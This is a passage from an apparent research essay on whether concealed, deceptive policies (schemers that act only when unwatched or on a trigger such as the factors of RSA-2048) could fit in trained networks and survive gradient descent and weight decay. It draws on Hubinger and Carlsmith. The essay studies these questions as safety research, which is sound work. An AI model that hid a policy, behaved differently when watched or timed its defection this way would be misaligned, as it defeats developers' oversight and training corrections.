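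In the keyed results, a person decides when to use the key, so the host's weights needn't contain a rule for when the secret network should appear. A concealed policy needs such a rule. If the rule is to recognise a fixed phrase, it takes few weights. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384 carry 280 bits, which at 3.6 bits per weight would take up the capacity of about 80 weights. Recognising that nobody is watching is much harder, and no one knows how many weights it would take. Much of the relevant knowledge may be there already, because a model that understands the world well will know how developers train and test models. The policy could also wait for a sign that is easy to verify, such as the factors of RSA-2048. But Carlsmith notes that so obvious a sign may never come, or may come only after the model has helped its developers to secure their systems. The keyed results don't include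 the capacity needed for any such rule, so here too they underestimate what a concealed policy would need.

The effect of giving the secret task its own loss term is less clear. The training methods of Guo and colleagues and *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* optimize for weights that suit both networks, which ordinary training does not do, so the host loses less performance than it otherwise would. But the secret loss also preserves the secret network when it interferes with the host. A concealed policy that contributed nothing to the objective it was trained on would have no such term to preserve it, and ordinary training would tend to remove the policies that most reduced the host's performance. Those that remained might then reduce it less than the engineered networks do.

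In Hubinger's account, the concealed aim doesn't need a separate loss term because the ordinary one rewards it. Training turns an aim the model already has into a long-term one, the model concludes that it should do well in training for now, and its performance improves. There is then no second policy that could be removed without affecting the host's performance. The relevant comparison would therefore be between a schemer and an honest model that does the task equally well, not between a host with a hidden network and a host without one.

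### Room in heavily trained language models

The last difference is that ResNet50 had far more capacity than its small-image tasks required, so adding a second task may barely affect its performance on the first. If current language models have less spare capacity, concealing a second task in them would reduce their performance more than the image-classifier results suggest.

The tiered language models are a better guide. They were trained on 100 tokens per weight, about five times the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Howe and Wingate's model with 14.7 million weights and one vocabulary was trained on about 8,900 tokens per weight, and their largest, with nearly a billion weights, on about 134. Adding a second vocabulary raised the loss by about 0.15 nats at both sizes, so over that range the amount of text per weight made little difference to the loss added by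 learning a language twice. The comparison rests on single runs and also varies the size of the model, so it can't rule out an effect.

Large models appear to have almost no idle storage, since the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured in 2025 can hold only a tiny fraction of the text such models train on. That figure comes from random strings, while the lower estimate of 2 bits is for factual knowledge. A model has to store more than facts, so the 1.6-bit difference isn't evidence of free space.

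Compression is weaker evidence than it seems that a large language model has room for a second policy. Engineers can delete whole layers, but those layers may still do something useful that the tests don't pick up. Rounding weights to four bits each, a common way to save memory, is even weaker evidence. If a full model stores 3.6 bits of information per weight, four bits are enough to hold it, so a model could still work after rounding even if it had no spare capacity.

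A model with no spare capacity can still take on a small policy with little increase in loss, because it can give up whatever helps its predictions least. The rough figure from the tiered models implies that a policy that displaced 1% of the weights would raise the loss by about 0.0013 nats. One guess, from the 2025 post on reasoning models, is that a few kilobytes are enough to make a model try hard and exploit what it already knows. If a concealed disposition were equally compact, it would take up about a millionth of the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights and raise the loss by around a ten-millionth of a nat.

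Applied to a function that needs half the weights, the same figure gives about 0.09 nats, which is of the same order as the 0.154 nats for a second vocabulary. This is a large extrapolation from two small models, but it suggests that what the hidden function has to store matters more than how full the host is. Spare capacity would be decisive for a policy that needed its own copy of the model's skills, but would matter little for one that redirects existing skills.

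### What a low designed cost is evidence for

There is a good case for reading the engineered results as bad news. Guo and colleagues hid complete classifiers that couldn't use any of the host's features, and the host's performance usually dropped by almost nothing. A concealed policy needs much less. It can use the host's knowledge, it may need only kilobytes of its own, and even Carlsmith's estimate of the extra computation comes to about 0.0001 nats on the rough conversion above. Standard fine-tuning has repeatedly given large models cue-dependent behaviour without clear harm to their other abilities, so low performance penalties aren't unique to weight keys. If training has as much slack as the doubters think, such a small penalty will not prevent a model from learning a concealed policy.

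The opposing argument is that these results show what a designer can do. In every keyed experiment, someone chose the second function, supplied its training data and gave it a loss. The builders of the tiered models went further and protected the host from the consequences. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of the behaviour is also design. Without such help, training can miss a solution that would barely impair the host, as it did in Howe and Wingate's models. Even if a network has space for a second policy and would lose little by carrying it, something in training must still produce that policy.

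The second case is right about how likely concealed policies are, a question on which the engineered results provide almost no evidence. The first case is stronger on whether limited capacity would prevent them. It needs only the fact that the least cost can't exceed the designed cost, and the assumption that a concealed policy is no harder to store than a whole classifier. That assumption is reasonable for a policy that reuses the host's skills and waits for a simple cue. It is much less secure for a policy that has to judge, under close supervision, whether to act yet, and keyed networks can't measure the cost of that judgement.

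### Small costs over long training

Training can remove concealed machinery even when the machinery raises the main-task loss by too little to detect in an experiment. Suppose a number $s$ sets the machinery's strength, from 1 for full strength to 0 for none, and the machinery adds $cs$ to the loss. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then lowers $s$ by $\eta c$. With $c = 0.001$ nats and $\eta = 0.01$, each step lowers $s$ by 0.00001, so 100,000 steps reduce it from 1 to 0.

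Real gradients are noisy, because every step uses a different sample of the data. The steady push grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, while the noise, if it is independent from step to step, grows only as the square root. With noise of size $\sigma$ in each gradient, the ratio of push to noise is

$$\frac{cT}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} = \frac{c\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$ and the same $c$, the push equals the noise after 10,000 steps, about the length of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and is three times as large as the noise after 100,000. If the cost is only 0.0001 nats, removal takes a million steps, when the push has only just matched the noise. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the argument depends on the length of training and that a "negligible" cost must be negligible over the whole run.

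Storage also matters if, as some theorists assume, training chooses among models that perform equally well with a probability that halves for every extra bit of complexity. A difference of 50 bits would then make one kind of model $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as likely as another. The same 50 bits would favour a schemer with a simple aim and count against one that needs an additional check. Hubinger reasons in roughly this way when he asks whether training leans towards deception by 10 bits, which developers might manage to counteract, or by 10,000. Carlsmith doesn't take the assumption for granted and compares shares of the network's resources instead. Much of the disagreement over whether small resource demands matter comes from this difference in approach.

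Developers also commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the loss pushes back. *The behavioral selection model* mentions the possibility that machinery which never affects behaviour in training might waste away. At the learning rate Howe and Wingate used, 0.00002, and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that received no gradient for a million steps would shrink to

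$$(1 - 0.00002 \times 0.1)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-2} \approx 0.14$$

of its size, provided the rate stayed constant. A concealed policy built from separate, unused parts would fade under this treatment. One that ran on the same weights as everyday skills would not, because the main task keeps those weights in use. Feature sharing would make a concealed policy cheaper and also help it to last.

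### Why gradient descent acts only on nearby alternatives

The main-task cost compares two trained networks that may share only their architecture. Gradient descent doesn't use that comparison, because it updates the current weights based only on how small changes to them would affect the loss. It therefore won't move toward a better network elsewhere unless the loss falls along the way.

A network with a single weight is enough to show this. Let its loss be

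$$L(w) = (w^2 - 1)^2 + 0.1\,w.$$

The curve has two valleys, one near $w = 1$ with a loss of about 0.1 and one near $w = -1$ with a loss of about −0.1. If training starts at 1.2 and takes small steps, it settles near 1. The loss in the other valley is 0.2 lower, but every small step towards it from there raises the loss.

Howe and Wingate's models behaved as if they were in the worse valley. Howe and Wingate tried five settings of weight decay on models with two to eight vocabularies, and the setting changed the final loss for a given number of vocabularies by less than 0.03 nats. Weight decay helped noticeably only when the training text also contained translations, and even then not always. When translations made up three quarters of the text, raising weight decay to 0.2 cut the loss of a model with six vocabularies to about 4.07 nats, but a model with five stayed at 4.34. The models with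 one vocabulary reached 3.93.

For a concealed policy, it therefore matters whether weakening it slightly would improve performance slightly. If the policy consists of a check added to a working host, weakening the check probably would, since the check takes up neurons and a slightly weaker one takes up slightly less of their capacity. But the behaviour that the check controls has no effect on the loss as long as the occasion for it never arises in training, so the gradient creates no pressure to change it.

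If instead the model does well because of its concealed aim, weakening that aim slightly may make the model slightly worse, even though an honest model of the same size would be better than both the original and the weakened version. Hubinger expects something similar when developers catch a model in deception and train against it. He thinks training would usually make the model a little more careful about when to act, because that is a much smaller change than replacing the aim.

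This matters less if training tends to reach the same solution from any starting point. Hubinger cites evidence on both sides. Some small networks that learn arithmetic memorise answers for a long time and then arrive at the exact rule, which suggests that the starting point doesn't matter much. But copies of the language model BERT that researchers fine-tuned on identical data sometimes performed very differently on other tests. If language models behave like the arithmetic networks, training could eventually reach even a distant honest alternative if it needed slightly fewer resources. Howe and Wingate's results resemble the BERT case, because the starting embeddings still determined which solution a model had reached after a million steps.
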